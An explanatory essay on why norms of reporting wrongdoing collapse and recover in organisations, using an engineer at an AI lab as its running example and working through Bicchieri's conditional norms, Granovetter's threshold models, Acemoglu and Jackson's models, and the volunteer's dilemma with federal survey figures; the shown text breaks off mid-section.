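# How norms of reporting wrongdoing collapse and recover inside organisations

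## What a reporting norm is and how expectations sustain it

A reporting norm is a shared expectation in a group that members who see wrongdoing or danger will report it, and that the others approve when they do. Hospitals, airlines and government offices rely on such norms because their staff often learn of a problem long before an inspector does. A reporting norm can last for years and then collapse quickly, and a new rule or hotline may not restore it. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have tried to explain why. The question now also arises at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

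An engineer might notice that the final draft of a safety report leaves out a failed test. There may be an innocent reason. Two colleagues were present at the test, and before she says anything, she wonders whether they would confirm what she saw. If they would, her manager would have to explain the omission, but if they were unwilling, she would be alone in questioning a report her manager had already signed.

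Internal reporting means raising the matter with someone inside the organisation, such as the manager, a hotline, the safety committee or the board. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing by one's own organisation to someone inside or outside it. The two overlap. The engineer does both if she tells the safety committee that somebody hid the failure, but few people would call her a whistleblower if she only points out that a page seems to have dropped out.

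Retaliation is harm done to a person because she reported, and it can come from colleagues as well as managers. The Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent US agency that hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed more than 40,000 of them in 2010. The Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) found that, among those who perceived reprisal for a report, 63.5% said that co-workers or managers had shunned them and 14.8% said that they had lost a grade. The US Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 made it illegal to retaliate through a personnel action, but shunning someone is not a personnel action. Retaliation can also reduce reporting among people who only saw or heard of it, which is called a chilling effect. A later Board study, quoted by the Whistleblowers Blog in *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*, warned that employees are less likely to believe that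 they can safely disclose wrongdoing if they think they have seen others suffer for it.

### Following a norm on condition

The engineer's hesitation fits an account of norms by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. She sets it out formally in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), and more plainly in *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild* (2017).

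Under Bicchieri's 2006 definition, a rule is a social norm in a population when enough members know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people will then follow the rule because they find the demand reasonable, while some also need to believe that somebody might punish or reward them. The "others" in these expectations are the people who matter to the person making the choice, known as her reference network. For the engineer, that may be the nine people in her test group, so a company-wide average could be a poor predictor of what she will do.

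Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it, because she distinguishes people who would follow a rule if their conditions were met from people who believe those conditions are met. An office in which no one has reported anything for five years may still be full of people who would report if they thought the others would. If so, only their beliefs about each other need to change, because they are already willing to report under the right conditions.

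One can test whether a practice is a norm in this sense by asking what people would do if they came to believe that most of those around them had stopped. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whatever her neighbours do, so that is a habit. An engineer who logs every anomaly because her checklist has a box for it probably has a habit too. A personal moral conviction is also unconditional, at least in principle. Someone who thinks it wrong to hide a failed test will speak up even if her team never does, though Bicchieri concedes that convictions falter under enough pressure. The same rule can be a conviction for one person and a norm for another, and the review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that one practice can be part custom and part norm across a group. Reporting in a real company is presumably such a mixture, and what matters is how much of it would stop if the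 expectations disappeared.

A legal duty also differs from a norm because formal penalties back it and it binds people whatever their colleagues think. US federal rules require every employee to disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption to the appropriate authorities. In the 2010 survey, 63% agreed that their agency actively encouraged reporting, but only 22% agreed that they would be praised at work for it. Praise is a rough measure of normative expectation, but the gap suggests that a formal duty, even with official encouragement, does not determine whether people think their workplace approves of reporting.

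Not everyone accepts that norms depend so heavily on expectations. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb norms through socialisation from infancy and then follow them for their own sake. If he were right, telling staff that their colleagues report would change nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) argues that the evidence fits his theory poorly, because strangers form new norms quickly, old patterns often end abruptly, and what people personally approve of is a poor guide to what they do. Kelly and Davis's *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* offers a more recent alternative that starts from the psychological mechanisms by which people acquire norms. Bicchieri herself calls her definition a rational reconstruction. She thinks that people mostly follow norms automatically, without consciously checking whether its conditions hold,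 and become aware of their expectations when somebody disappoints them.

### How an expectation makes itself true

Suppose the engineer and one colleague both saw the failed test, and each must decide whether to speak without knowing what the other will do. Bicchieri's analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which both players do worse by following their private interests than by cooperating, applies to their choice. The table ranks the four possible outcomes from the engineer's point of view.

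| Rank | If she cares only about her own position | If she follows the norm on condition |
|---|---|---|
| Best | He speaks, she keeps quiet | Both speak |
| Second | Both speak | Neither speaks |
| Third | Neither speaks | He speaks, she keeps quiet |
| Worst | She speaks alone | She speaks alone |

With the first ranking, she does better by keeping quiet whatever he does. He reasons the same way, so the failure stays out of the report even though both would have preferred that both spoke. With the second ranking, her best choice depends on his. This gives two equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. Both speak if each expects the other to speak, and both keep quiet if each expects silence. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, because acting on it makes it correct. A team that expects silence therefore sees more silence every week,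 so experience does not correct the expectation.

She usually does not know which ranking her colleague has. On Bicchieri's account, she speaks up if she thinks he is likely enough to share the norm. If he then claims not to remember the test, she lowers her estimate, and she and anyone else who was in the room may keep quiet the next time.

In a larger group, people also differ in how many others they need to expect to report before they will report themselves. One engineer speaks up if she expects a handful of colleagues to do the same, while another does so only if she expects nearly everybody to. The tipping point is the expected share of reporters above which reporting spreads and below which it dies out, and simple numerical models can locate it. Below that point, the most cautious people stop reporting first, which lowers the share of reporters the rest expect, and the next most cautious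 then stop too. Removing the cause of this collapse need not reverse it, a property called hysteresis. For example, after a bullying manager leaves, employees may still expect each other to say nothing.

People's expectations about what others think can also be wrong. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1972 study in which all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. *Diagnosing Norms* says that pluralistic ignorance thrives where people can see each other's conduct but cannot talk frankly, and where each person takes the others' conduct as sincere while knowing that her own is not. Reporting fits this description well, because colleagues see each other stay silent in meetings, whereas reports often travel through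 confidential channels. Eighty per cent of the federal employees surveyed in 2010 said that being able to report without disclosing their identity would be important to them. Confidentiality protects people who report, but it probably also leaves their colleagues thinking that nobody reports.

A gap between opinion and behaviour does not by itself establish pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri discusses survey figures from Sudan that put the prevalence of female genital cutting among women aged 15 to 49 at 89.3% and support for it at 23.7%. The women might not have known how many others disliked the practice, or they might have known and had no choice. The survey measured their attitudes but not their expectations, so it could not show which explanation was right. Similarly, a team is not in pluralistic ignorance if its members all know that the others disapprove of the missing test result, but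 they all fear the manager.

Even a correct belief about colleagues may not be enough without common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If each engineer receives a private message saying that most of the team would back a colleague who spoke up, she doesn't know whether the others have read it too. If someone reads the same result aloud to the whole team, everyone knows that the others have heard it. They may still have doubts, because Bicchieri argues that people will abandon a bad norm only if they believe both that the information is accurate and that the others are committed to changing.

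### Silence with a plainer cause

Much silence is not self-fulfilling in this way. If a collapse in reporting is self-fulfilling, changing only what people believe about their colleagues should change whether they report. Bicchieri prefers to test this experimentally, by telling one group how others behaved in the same situation, telling a second group nothing, and comparing how the two behave. Where an experiment isn't possible, she suggests the less precise method of asking people what they would do if most of those around them acted differently. Lasting differences in reporting between similar teams under the same managers and rules would also support the diagnosis, as would silence that outlasts its original cause.

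Five rival explanations predict something different. The middle column gives the share of federal employees in the 2010 survey who said a related concern would affect, to some or a great extent, their decision to report.

| Why people keep quiet | Related concern, 2010 | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fear of managers | 37%: suspension, demotion or dismissal | Reports return soon after the manager leaves or protection becomes credible; news about colleagues has no effect |
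| A belief that nothing will be done | 54%: nothing would be done to stop it | Reports rise once staff see managers act on earlier ones, even if they learn nothing about colleagues |
| Ignorance of the channel | 33%: not knowing whom to tell | Silent staff cannot say where a report should go, and begin to report once someone tells them |
| Disagreement about whether the conduct is wrong | 58%: it might not count as wrongdoing | Asked in private, silent staff call the conduct acceptable |
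| Leaving it to someone else | 34%: someone else had already reported it | People report less when they expect more colleagues to report |

The figures are a reason to take each of these explanations seriously. They cannot show how important each one is compared with a self-fulfilling collapse, because respondents were imagining a future case and the list had no item about how many colleagues would report.

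Fear of managers has a basis in experience. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of the federal employees who felt they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals. But fear is a rival to the explanation based on expectations only if it does not depend on how many colleagues people expect to speak. It may depend on this, because a manager can easily punish one engineer but would find it much harder to punish twelve. One could ask staff what would happen to someone who reported alone, and what would happen to the same person if five colleagues reported with her. Matching answers would suggest that the fear does not depend on numbers. A general finding that people are afraid is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) associates weak speak-up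 cultures with fear of retaliation and doubt about confidentiality, which we would expect under either explanation.

The belief that reporting is futile seems to deter at least as many people as fear does. *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (Institute of Business Ethics, 2024) reports a survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries, in which 34% cited fear for their job as a deterrent and the same share doubted that their organisation would take corrective action. Gallup found that 22% gave inaction as a reason for not having reported unethical behaviour, and 20% gave retaliation. Some managers ignore everyone, and staff who believe this about them are right. Others act only when several people report the same thing. Under a manager of that sort, an employee who says "nothing will be done" may be predicting that her colleagues won't report it too. To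 find out whether she is, one can look at what managers have done with reports from a single person.

The most common concern in the federal survey, at 74%, was lack of sufficient proof, which can reflect either uncertainty about the facts or doubt that colleagues will confirm them. The engineer has good proof if her two colleagues confirm what she saw, but not much if they don't. If she reports once she has a copy of the test log, without caring what the others will say, the facts were the obstacle. Disagreement about right and wrong is simpler to check, by asking people both whether they think the omission is wrong and whether they think their colleagues do. Where people really disagree, many will answer no to the first question, whereas in pluralistic ignorance most answer yes to the first and no to the second.

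Leaving it to someone else contrasts most sharply with following a reporting norm, because expectations have the opposite effect. An engineer with this motive fits neither column of the earlier table of outcomes. She would most like her colleague to report the failure while she keeps quiet, but if she expects him to say nothing, she would rather report it alone than let it stay hidden. Learning that most of her colleagues would report makes her less likely to do so, whereas it makes someone who follows a reporting norm conditionally more likely to report. The two motives also differ when the engineer knows that she was the only witness. She then has nobody to leave the report to, but she may still keep quiet if she expects no one to support her afterwards.

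## Simple models in which reporting and silence are both stable

Suppose the engineer who saw the failed test gains 4 if she reports the omission and her colleagues back her, loses 6 if she reports it and nobody backs her, and gets 0 if she keeps quiet. Let p be the probability that her colleagues will back her. On average, reporting is worth 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6, so it beats silence only if p is above 0.6. If p is 0.55, she thinks support is more likely than not, but she would still lose 0.5 on average by reporting.

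*History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) builds its theory on the same game. Reporting is worthwhile in this game only if the probability of support exceeds a/(a + b), where b is the gain from reporting with support and a is the loss from reporting without it.

If the engineer's colleague has the same payoffs, each gains 4 by reporting when the other is certain to report and loses 6 when the other is certain to keep quiet. This game has two equilibria, one in which both report and one in which both keep quiet, as does the game between two people who follow the norm conditionally. The balancing point between them is a probability of exactly 0.6 that the colleague will report. At that point the engineer is indifferent, and she would report if her estimate were slightly higher and keep quiet if it were slightly lower. The same reasoning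 applies to a whole department in which everyone reports or no one does. A silent department would be better off if everyone in it reported, but no one can bring that about alone.

Protecting people who report lowers the balancing point. If a company cuts the loss from 6 to 2, the engineer needs only a one-in-three chance of support. If managers instead take more serious action on reports, raising the gain from 4 to 9, she needs a two-in-five chance. Neither change removes the silent equilibrium, because someone who is sure of standing alone still loses by reporting. It disappears only if a person who reports alone does at least as well as one who says nothing, which is a much more demanding standard than most protection policies set.

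### When people differ in how much support they need

The game gives everyone the same payoffs, but Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) lets people differ. A person's threshold is the share of the group she would have to see act before acting herself. His main example is a riot, but he also discusses strikes, where he expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it, because a small number of strikers is easy to punish. The same is presumably true of reporting.

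Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. An inspector who compares an office full of reports with an office that has one complainant could easily make the same mistake of inferring that the people in them are very different.

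In each period, the people who act are those whose thresholds are no higher than the share who acted in the previous period. This gives r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share acting in period t and F(x) is the share of people with thresholds of x or less. The share acting stops changing when F(r) = r. Some distributions of thresholds have three such points. The lowest and highest are stable, and the middle one is the tipping point. Granovetter's crowds start with nobody acting, so they stop at the lowest point, while a group that starts above the tipping point settles at the highest.

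The average threshold is a poor guide to the result. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varies only the spread. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six. Just above that standard deviation, the number of rioters jumps to nearly 100. Two workforces could therefore have the same average willingness to speak up in a staff survey even though only one of them will report wrongdoing.

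Chance can also make similar groups behave differently. Suppose a city's inhabitants have the evenly spread thresholds of the first example, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% will have one person willing to start and nobody willing to follow. So about half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, even though the city as a whole has the mix of thresholds that gives a riot of 100. Two departments that hire from the same pool of applicants could differ in the same way. Lasting differences between similar teams are therefore weaker evidence of self-fulfilling silence, because one or two individuals may account for them.

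Granovetter also lets people give more weight to some members of the crowd, such as friends. Suppose a woman in a crowd of 100 has a threshold of 50%, and 48 people have joined. If she weights everyone equally, she stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of them have joined, and she counts each friend twice, she in effect sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. This weighting is a numerical version of Bicchieri's reference network.

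A threshold covers only part of what Bicchieri means by a norm, however, because it specifies how many others must act but not what they approve of. Granovetter stresses this distinction, citing interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to steal cars but had low thresholds for joining in because they would have lost status by refusing. Likewise, high thresholds for reporting in an office would not show that anyone there thinks silence is right.

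### A collapse that outlasts its cause

Suppose an organisation has 100 staff. Ten will report any wrongdoing they see, whatever their colleagues do. Sixty will report if they expect at least 40 of the 100 to be willing to report. Thirty will never report. Each month, everyone learns how many people were willing to report the month before and expects the same number again.

If staff expect 70 people to report, the sixty are willing to report, and together with the ten they make 70. If staff expect 10, the sixty keep quiet and only the ten report. Both expectations come true, so 10 and 70 are both equilibria. The tipping point between them is 40.

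Suppose 70 staff are reporting and a manager publicly humiliates someone who reported a fault. Nobody's threshold changes, but staff now guess that only 35 of their colleagues would still report. That is below 40, so the sixty keep quiet, and the number reporting falls to 10. The guess of 35 was too low when people made it, since 70 were still willing to report if they expected enough colleagues to do the same. By the following month it is too high, so staff revise it down to 10, where it stays. If the incident had lowered expectations only to 45, all 70 would have gone on reporting and the organisation would have recovered within a month.

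The manager then leaves. The staff expect 10 reporters and see 10, so his departure gives them no reason to revise their expectations. Reporting therefore stays at 10 after he has gone, an effect called hysteresis.

Suppose the organisation next introduces a protection that persuades some of the sixty to report unconditionally. The table shows how many people are willing to report each month.

| Situation | Always report | Staff first expect | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
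|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Incident lowers expectations to 45 | 10 | 45 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Incident lowers expectations to 35 | 10 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After the collapse, weak protection | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After the collapse, strong protection | 40 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Strong protection later ends | 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Under the weak protection, reporting doubles to 20 and stays there, because 20 is still below the tipping point of 40. With 39 unconditional reporters, it would stay at 39. With 40, the remaining 30 conditional reporters would join in the second month, bringing the number to 70. Below the tipping point, each extra unconditional reporter adds only one report, so anyone who judged the policy by its early results would not expect the jump at 40.

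The last row shows how hysteresis can benefit the organisation. If the protection ends after reporting has recovered, and staff still expect 70 to report, then 70 continue to do so. A strong enough protection can therefore have a permanent effect even if it is temporary, while a weak one has to stay in force permanently just to hold reporting at 20. Relying on this would be risky in practice, because withdrawing a protection might itself lower expectations.

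Preventing the collapse would also have required a much smaller change than reversing it. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that the chance of support equals the share of staff who report, and that support is worth 4 as before. A threshold of 40% then means that someone who reports alone loses about 2.7. The organisation would have had to reduce that loss by about a fifth to keep the sixty reporting when they expected only 35 others to report. To bring them back once they expect only 10 others, it has to reduce the loss by five-sixths.

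All this depends on staff knowing how many of their colleagues report. Granovetter describes cases in which enough people have acted to pass many others' thresholds, but those others do not know it and so do nothing. He treats this as pluralistic ignorance. In the example, if the strong protection works through a confidential channel and nobody hears about the forty, staff will go on expecting 10 and the sixty will never recover as a group. The organisation would have to publish the number of reports as well as protect the people who make them.

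The single tipping point of 40 is also a simplification. If the sixty had a range of thresholds, the collapse would probably take several months. Nobody can observe a person's threshold until that person acts. Granovetter suggests inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopt a practice, and he reports one attempt. David Dozier used records from 23 Korean villages to predict how family planning would spread. He estimated thresholds from women's backgrounds in 18 villages and tested the predictions in the other five. The threshold method beat ordinary statistical prediction only when background explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and some of the background data dated from after the adoptions it was meant to predict. Experimenters have since measured tipping points more directly in the laboratory.

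Granovetter says his model would be pointless if nearly all thresholds were at 0% or 100%. In such a workplace, some people would report regardless of what others do, and the rest would never report. Changing expectations would then have no effect, and managers would do better to turn refusers into reporters one at a time.

### History and visible leaders

The threshold model shows how a group can settle at 10 or at 70, but it takes the starting expectation as given. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, Acemoglu and Jackson object that simply equating norms with equilibria does not explain why one society has a particular norm and another does not, or how a society gets out of a bad one.

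Their 2015 model adds a history, in which people arrive one after another, as new staff do. Each person chooses once whether to cooperate, and that choice applies to her dealings with both her predecessor and her successor. She sees only a noisy signal of what her predecessor did. A few people always cooperate or never do, whatever they expect from others. A few are prominent, meaning that everyone who comes later sees exactly what they did.

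Under this rule, a new employee reports if she thinks it likely enough that her predecessor reported and that her successor will, based on a weighted average of the two probabilities. With the engineer's payoffs, that average must be at least 60%. Suppose that she weights the two equally, that 5% of people always report and another 5% never do, and that even the clearest sign of whether a predecessor reported or stayed silent is only four times as likely after one choice as after the other.

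Suppose the last prominent person reported, and everyone since has done the same except those who never report. The employee starts from a 95% chance that her predecessor reported, and the worst sign she could see lowers this to 83%. She sees a 95% chance that her successor will report, so the average of the two is 89%, which is high enough for her to report. If the last prominent person kept quiet, she starts from a 5% chance that her predecessor reported, and the best sign she could see raises this only to 17%. Even with a 95% chance that her successor would report, the average would be 56%, which is too low, so she keeps quiet. The payoffs and the quality of the information are the same in both cases, but she interprets the information in light of what the last prominent person did, which everybody remembers.

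With these numbers, silence is the only possible outcome after a remembered silence, but both reporting and silence are possible after a remembered report. Someone who came directly after a leader who had reported would still keep quiet if she thought her successor had only a 5% chance of reporting, because the average of 100% and 5% is 52.5%, which is too low for her to report. Acemoglu and Jackson concentrate on the most cooperative equilibrium their assumptions allow.

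An ordinary employee who reports when others are silent has little influence, because her successor sees only a faint sign of what she did and will probably misread it. But a leader's successor sees what she did, knows that everyone later will see it too, and can expect them to act on it. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that such a leader will switch a silent group to cooperation if the sign from her own predecessor is good enough and the risk is not too high. At a loss of 6 the risk is too high even for her, because the best average she can hope for is the same 56%. At a loss of 4 she needs an average of only 50%. She can be 95% sure of her successor, so a chance slightly above 5% that her predecessor reported is enough. Modest protection against loss can therefore make it worthwhile for a leader to report first, and others then follow her example.

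In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a person whose choice all later people see is at least as willing to cooperate as one whose choice only her successor sees clearly, and under some conditions she is more willing. Visibility helps even when it comes late, because people who act in the meantime adjust to what they know others will find out. On this reasoning, a company could encourage people to report now by publishing the outcomes of reports a year later. Publicly announced policies can have a similar effect. The VoxEU article gives the example of an amnesty for past bad behaviour, which changes expectations as well as incentives, provided people widely understand and believe it.

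A leader's influence can also fade when cooperation is riskier. The first person after a leader who reported knows what the leader did. The second has to allow for the chance that her predecessor was someone who never reports, and the third must also consider that her predecessor saw a bad sign and gave up. Each is a little more doubtful than the last, so reporting declines even though nothing has gone wrong. More accurate information about predecessors makes universal reporting harder to sustain, because clearly seeing one colleague stay silent is enough to deter the next person.

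One of Acemoglu and Jackson's examples is Nelson Mandela, who wore the South African rugby team's jersey, long a symbol of apartheid, when he presented the team with the 1995 World Cup. Another is a police force in which an officer gains from taking bribes only if his or her partner takes them too. In that example, corruption is the "cooperative" action, and a commissioner who wants to end it has to make some honest act highly visible. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, and a historian could explain each in other ways.

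In one extension of the model, people can make a sacrifice to become prominent, for example by risking their careers to make a concern public. Acemoglu and Jackson point out that this can delay change, because anyone who expects the next person to make the sacrifice has less reason to make it.

### When one report is enough

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which any member of a group can provide something worth U to everyone at a personal cost K, where U is greater than K. One volunteer is enough, but if nobody volunteers, everyone gets 0. Reporting a road hazard is a typical case. According to *Let George Do It*, the hazard will go unreported if everybody believes that someone else will call.

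Everyone reporting is not an equilibrium in this game, because each person would save K by leaving it to the others. Everyone staying silent is not one either, because any one person would gain U − K by reporting. Exactly one person reports in some equilibria, but members who have not discussed it cannot know who that person should be. If nothing distinguishes the members, the natural solution is for each to keep quiet with the same probability, q.

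To find q, compare the two choices in a group of N people. Someone who reports gets U − K for certain. Someone who keeps quiet gets U unless all the other N − 1 people also keep quiet, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so her average is U(1 − q^(N−1)). She will leave her choice to chance only if the two are equal:

U − K = U(1 − q^(N−1)), so q^(N−1) = K/U, and q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).

Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, tested this with students at the University of Mannheim, using a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50. The table compares the equilibrium with the students' choices. The bottom row assumes that people choose independently at the rate he observed.

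| | Two people | Five people |
|---|---|---|
| Each person keeps quiet, in equilibrium | 50% | 84% |
| Nobody reports, in equilibrium | 25% | 42% |
| Students who kept quiet | 39% | 72% |
| Nobody reports, at the students' rate | 15% | 19% |

In equilibrium, adding three witnesses makes it more likely that nobody reports. Each person's average payoff is 50, the same as if she always reported, so she gains nothing from being able to leave it to others. The students acted more often than they would in equilibrium. They were less likely to act in the larger group, but at their rates the risk that nobody would report rises only from 15% to 19%.

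Later work makes the effect of group size look even less regular. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran the game in groups of 3 to about 100 people and found that willingness to volunteer neither rose nor fell steadily with group size. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, shows that if people have some aversion to unknown odds, large groups will contain some members who always volunteer and others who never do, so somebody is certain to act. Diekmann's formula alone is therefore not enough to conclude that large departments leave hazards unreported.

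The formula's predictions are least accurate when people's costs differ. If one of two people can act at a cost of 10 and the other at a cost of 50, the low-cost person keeps quiet half the time in the mixed equilibrium, and the high-cost person a tenth of the time. In Diekmann's experiment the proportions were 5% for the low-cost person and 81% for the high-cost person. The students seem to have found it obvious who should act. A workplace can use this by giving one person the job of reporting and keeping her cost of doing so low, because everyone then knows who is expected to report.

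### Which model fits a workplace

The engineer's choice depends on which game she is in. Suppose she thinks her one colleague is 70% likely to report. In the game at the start of this section, she reports, because 70% is above the 60% she needs. In the volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50, she reports only if she thinks he is less than 50% likely to report, so she leaves the reporting to him.

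The two situations differ in whether a second report makes the first reporter better off. It does not when the hazard is easy to verify, managers act on a single report, and reporting mainly takes time or trouble, as with a blocked fire exit or a fault that anyone can check in a log. In such cases, telling staff that "everyone here reports problems" could reduce reporting. When a report accuses someone, or rests on one person's memory against a manager's, a second report makes the first more credible and its author harder to punish. The tipping model fits these cases better. Both situations may occur on one hospital ward, where nurses each assume that a colleague has logged a broken pump and also say nothing about a surgeon's misconduct because they expect no one to support them.

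Some cases combine the two. Suppose a manager ignores a complaint until three people have made it, then acts. An employee who expects no other complaints has no reason to make one. If she expects exactly two, hers will make the manager act, and if she expects ten, hers is unnecessary. Her willingness to complain therefore rises with the number she expects and then falls. In Granovetter's example, people avoid a restaurant both when it is empty and when it is so full that they would have to wait. He warns that his model does not cover such people, and that participation in a group of them may keep rising and falling although nothing in the situation has changed.

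All of these models leave out the manager's choices. Whether a report brings a gain of 4 or a loss of 6 depends on what she does with it, but the models fix those numbers in advance, so they cannot explain why she would act on one report and suppress another. Economists who model hierarchies include that decision in the game, along with the colleague's decision to confirm or deny a report.

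## Models of reporting inside a hierarchy

The engineer's colleagues may have their own reasons not to confirm what she saw. One skipped a calibration on the day of the test and fears an investigation would uncover it. The other did nothing wrong, but next month he will need help from the person who left the result out. Her manager may be unwilling to investigate on one person's word. Economists have modelled each of these situations. In some models silence is self-fulfilling, while in others people's incentives keep them silent even when they judge each other correctly.

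### Colleagues who have broken the rules themselves

In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), Acemoglu and Jackson analyse people in the position of the colleague who skipped the calibration. Their examples include tax evasion, corruption and workplace safety. Each person decides how far to go in a behaviour that harms others, such as cutting corners, and then works with a randomly assigned partner. People differ in how much they want to cut corners, but everyone prefers a partner with similar habits. Two police officers, for instance, find it harder to work together if only one of them takes small bribes.

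The law sets a cap on this behaviour. An authority detects some breaches itself and learns of the others only if the partner reports them. It fines anyone it catches and brings that person's behaviour down to the cap. Someone who keeps within the cap always reports a partner who exceeds it, because reporting reduces both the harm she suffers and the mismatch between them. Someone who exceeds the cap never reports, because the investigators would look at her conduct too.

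In this model, a rule-breaker's chance of being caught depends on how many other people break the rule. Suppose the authority detects 10% of breaches by itself. If 90% of staff keep the rule, a rule-breaker has a 91% chance of being caught. If only 20% keep it, the chance is 28%. With a fine of 10, the expected penalty is 9.1 in the first workplace and 2.8 in the second, so a person who gains 5 by breaking the rule will obey it in the first and break it in the second. By breaking it, she also gives up her own ability to report, which makes it safer for the next person to break the rule.

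Acemoglu and Jackson prove that universal obedience is always an equilibrium. If the fine is below a certain level, there are also at least two equilibria in which some people break the law. Above that level, universal obedience is the only equilibrium, because a few people would always rather obey the law, and even a small chance that one of them will report is enough to deter the rest. An increase that leaves the fine below that level can reduce the number of law-breakers but lead those who remain to break the law by more. They escape punishment only when their partner is also a law-breaker, so they adjust their behaviour to match the other law-breakers, who are now a more extreme group.

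In this model, a norm is the pattern of behaviour people expect from others, whether or not they approve of it. The model leaves out retaliation, as Acemoglu and Jackson acknowledge, so an honest person loses nothing by reporting, which is rarely true at work. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Jackson (2014) assume that reporting leaves the person who reports worse off. They find that everyone then tolerates some breaches just above the cap, so the rule people enforce is laxer than the written one.

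Acemoglu and Jackson also consider two laws at once. If a person who breaks either law can no longer report breaches of either, a very strict second law leads more people to break the first. A hospital could create this problem by making late charting a disciplinary offence. If nearly every nurse sometimes charts late, nearly every nurse who sees a surgeon operate drunk has something to hide. Relaxing the charting rule might then increase reporting more than enforcing it would. An amnesty for rule-breakers who report would address the problem directly, and Acemoglu and Jackson expect it to increase reporting greatly.

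### Why a sudden strict rule can backfire

The effect of a new rule depends on existing habits. In a hypothetical plant, older staff skip five of every ten safety checks, as an old rule allowed. When two coworkers skip different numbers of checks per ten, the mismatch lowers each one's payoff by the square of the difference. Inspectors catch 5% of breaches, and the fine is 40. For simplicity, nobody has a personal preference about how many checks to skip or minds the danger.

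The plant now announces that new recruits may skip only two checks. A recruit who obeys skips three fewer than her older colleague, and that difference costs her 9. If she skips five like him, she bears no cost unless the inspectors catch her. She would then pay the fine and have to skip only two anyway, for a total cost of 49. The chance of being caught is 5%, so her expected cost is 2.45. Her colleague could report her, since the old rule still covers him and he hasn't broken it. But he would then have to work with someone who skips two, which would cost him 9, so he keeps quiet and she skips five. When the next recruits arrive, she is the older colleague, and she cannot report them because she has broken the rule herself.

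If the plant first lowers the limit from five to four, a recruit loses only 1 by obeying but an expected 2.05 (5% of 41) by breaking the rule, so she obeys. The next recruits face a limit of three and colleagues who skip four, so the figures are the same and they obey too. After a third step lowers the limit to two, anyone who tried to skip five would be working with a colleague who skips two, and that colleague would save 9 by reporting her.

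Acemoglu and Jackson prove a general version of this result. After the sudden change, everyone in the next generation breaks the law. Later, some people who prefer to be careful obey and start reporting, but society still ends up at the lowest level of compliance that the law can sustain. If a series of laws reaches the same limit gradually, everyone complies throughout. Acemoglu and Jackson illustrate the failure of sudden bans with duelling, which Louis XIII outlawed in 1626. Officers in the French army still fought thousands of duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, and the authorities detected few without help from witnesses.

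The proof applies when the authority rarely detects breaches itself, people care a great deal about matching their colleagues, and they look only to those who came before them. A sudden rule can also succeed if the fine is high enough to make universal obedience the only equilibrium. During gradual tightening, people go on skipping checks, which the comparison of final outcomes omits. A plant where one missed check could kill someone may do better to pay for more inspectors.

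### Honest colleagues who need the wrongdoer

In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a colleague who has broken no rule would report wrongdoing. *Black sheep and walls of silence* (Muehlheusser and Roider, 2008) explains why he might stay silent if he needs a favour next month. The paper opens with a German court case from 2003, in which a DaimlerChrysler test driver tailgated a slower car on the motorway. The slower car's driver lost control, and she and her two-year-old daughter died. The case depended on when the test driver had left headquarters, and his colleagues said they could not remember. The court convicted him on the evidence of two motorists he had overtaken. The paper also cites an anonymous survey of US police officers in which 46% said they had witnessed misconduct and concealed it.

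Their model has a potential wrongdoer and an honest colleague who may work together for two periods. She is either conscientious, meaning that reporting is no burden to her, or reluctant, meaning that it takes her time and trouble. The wrongdoer does not know which she is. In the second period, she has no future with him to protect, so she reports any misconduct if conscientious and only serious misconduct if reluctant. But in the first period, a report would also affect what he thinks of her.

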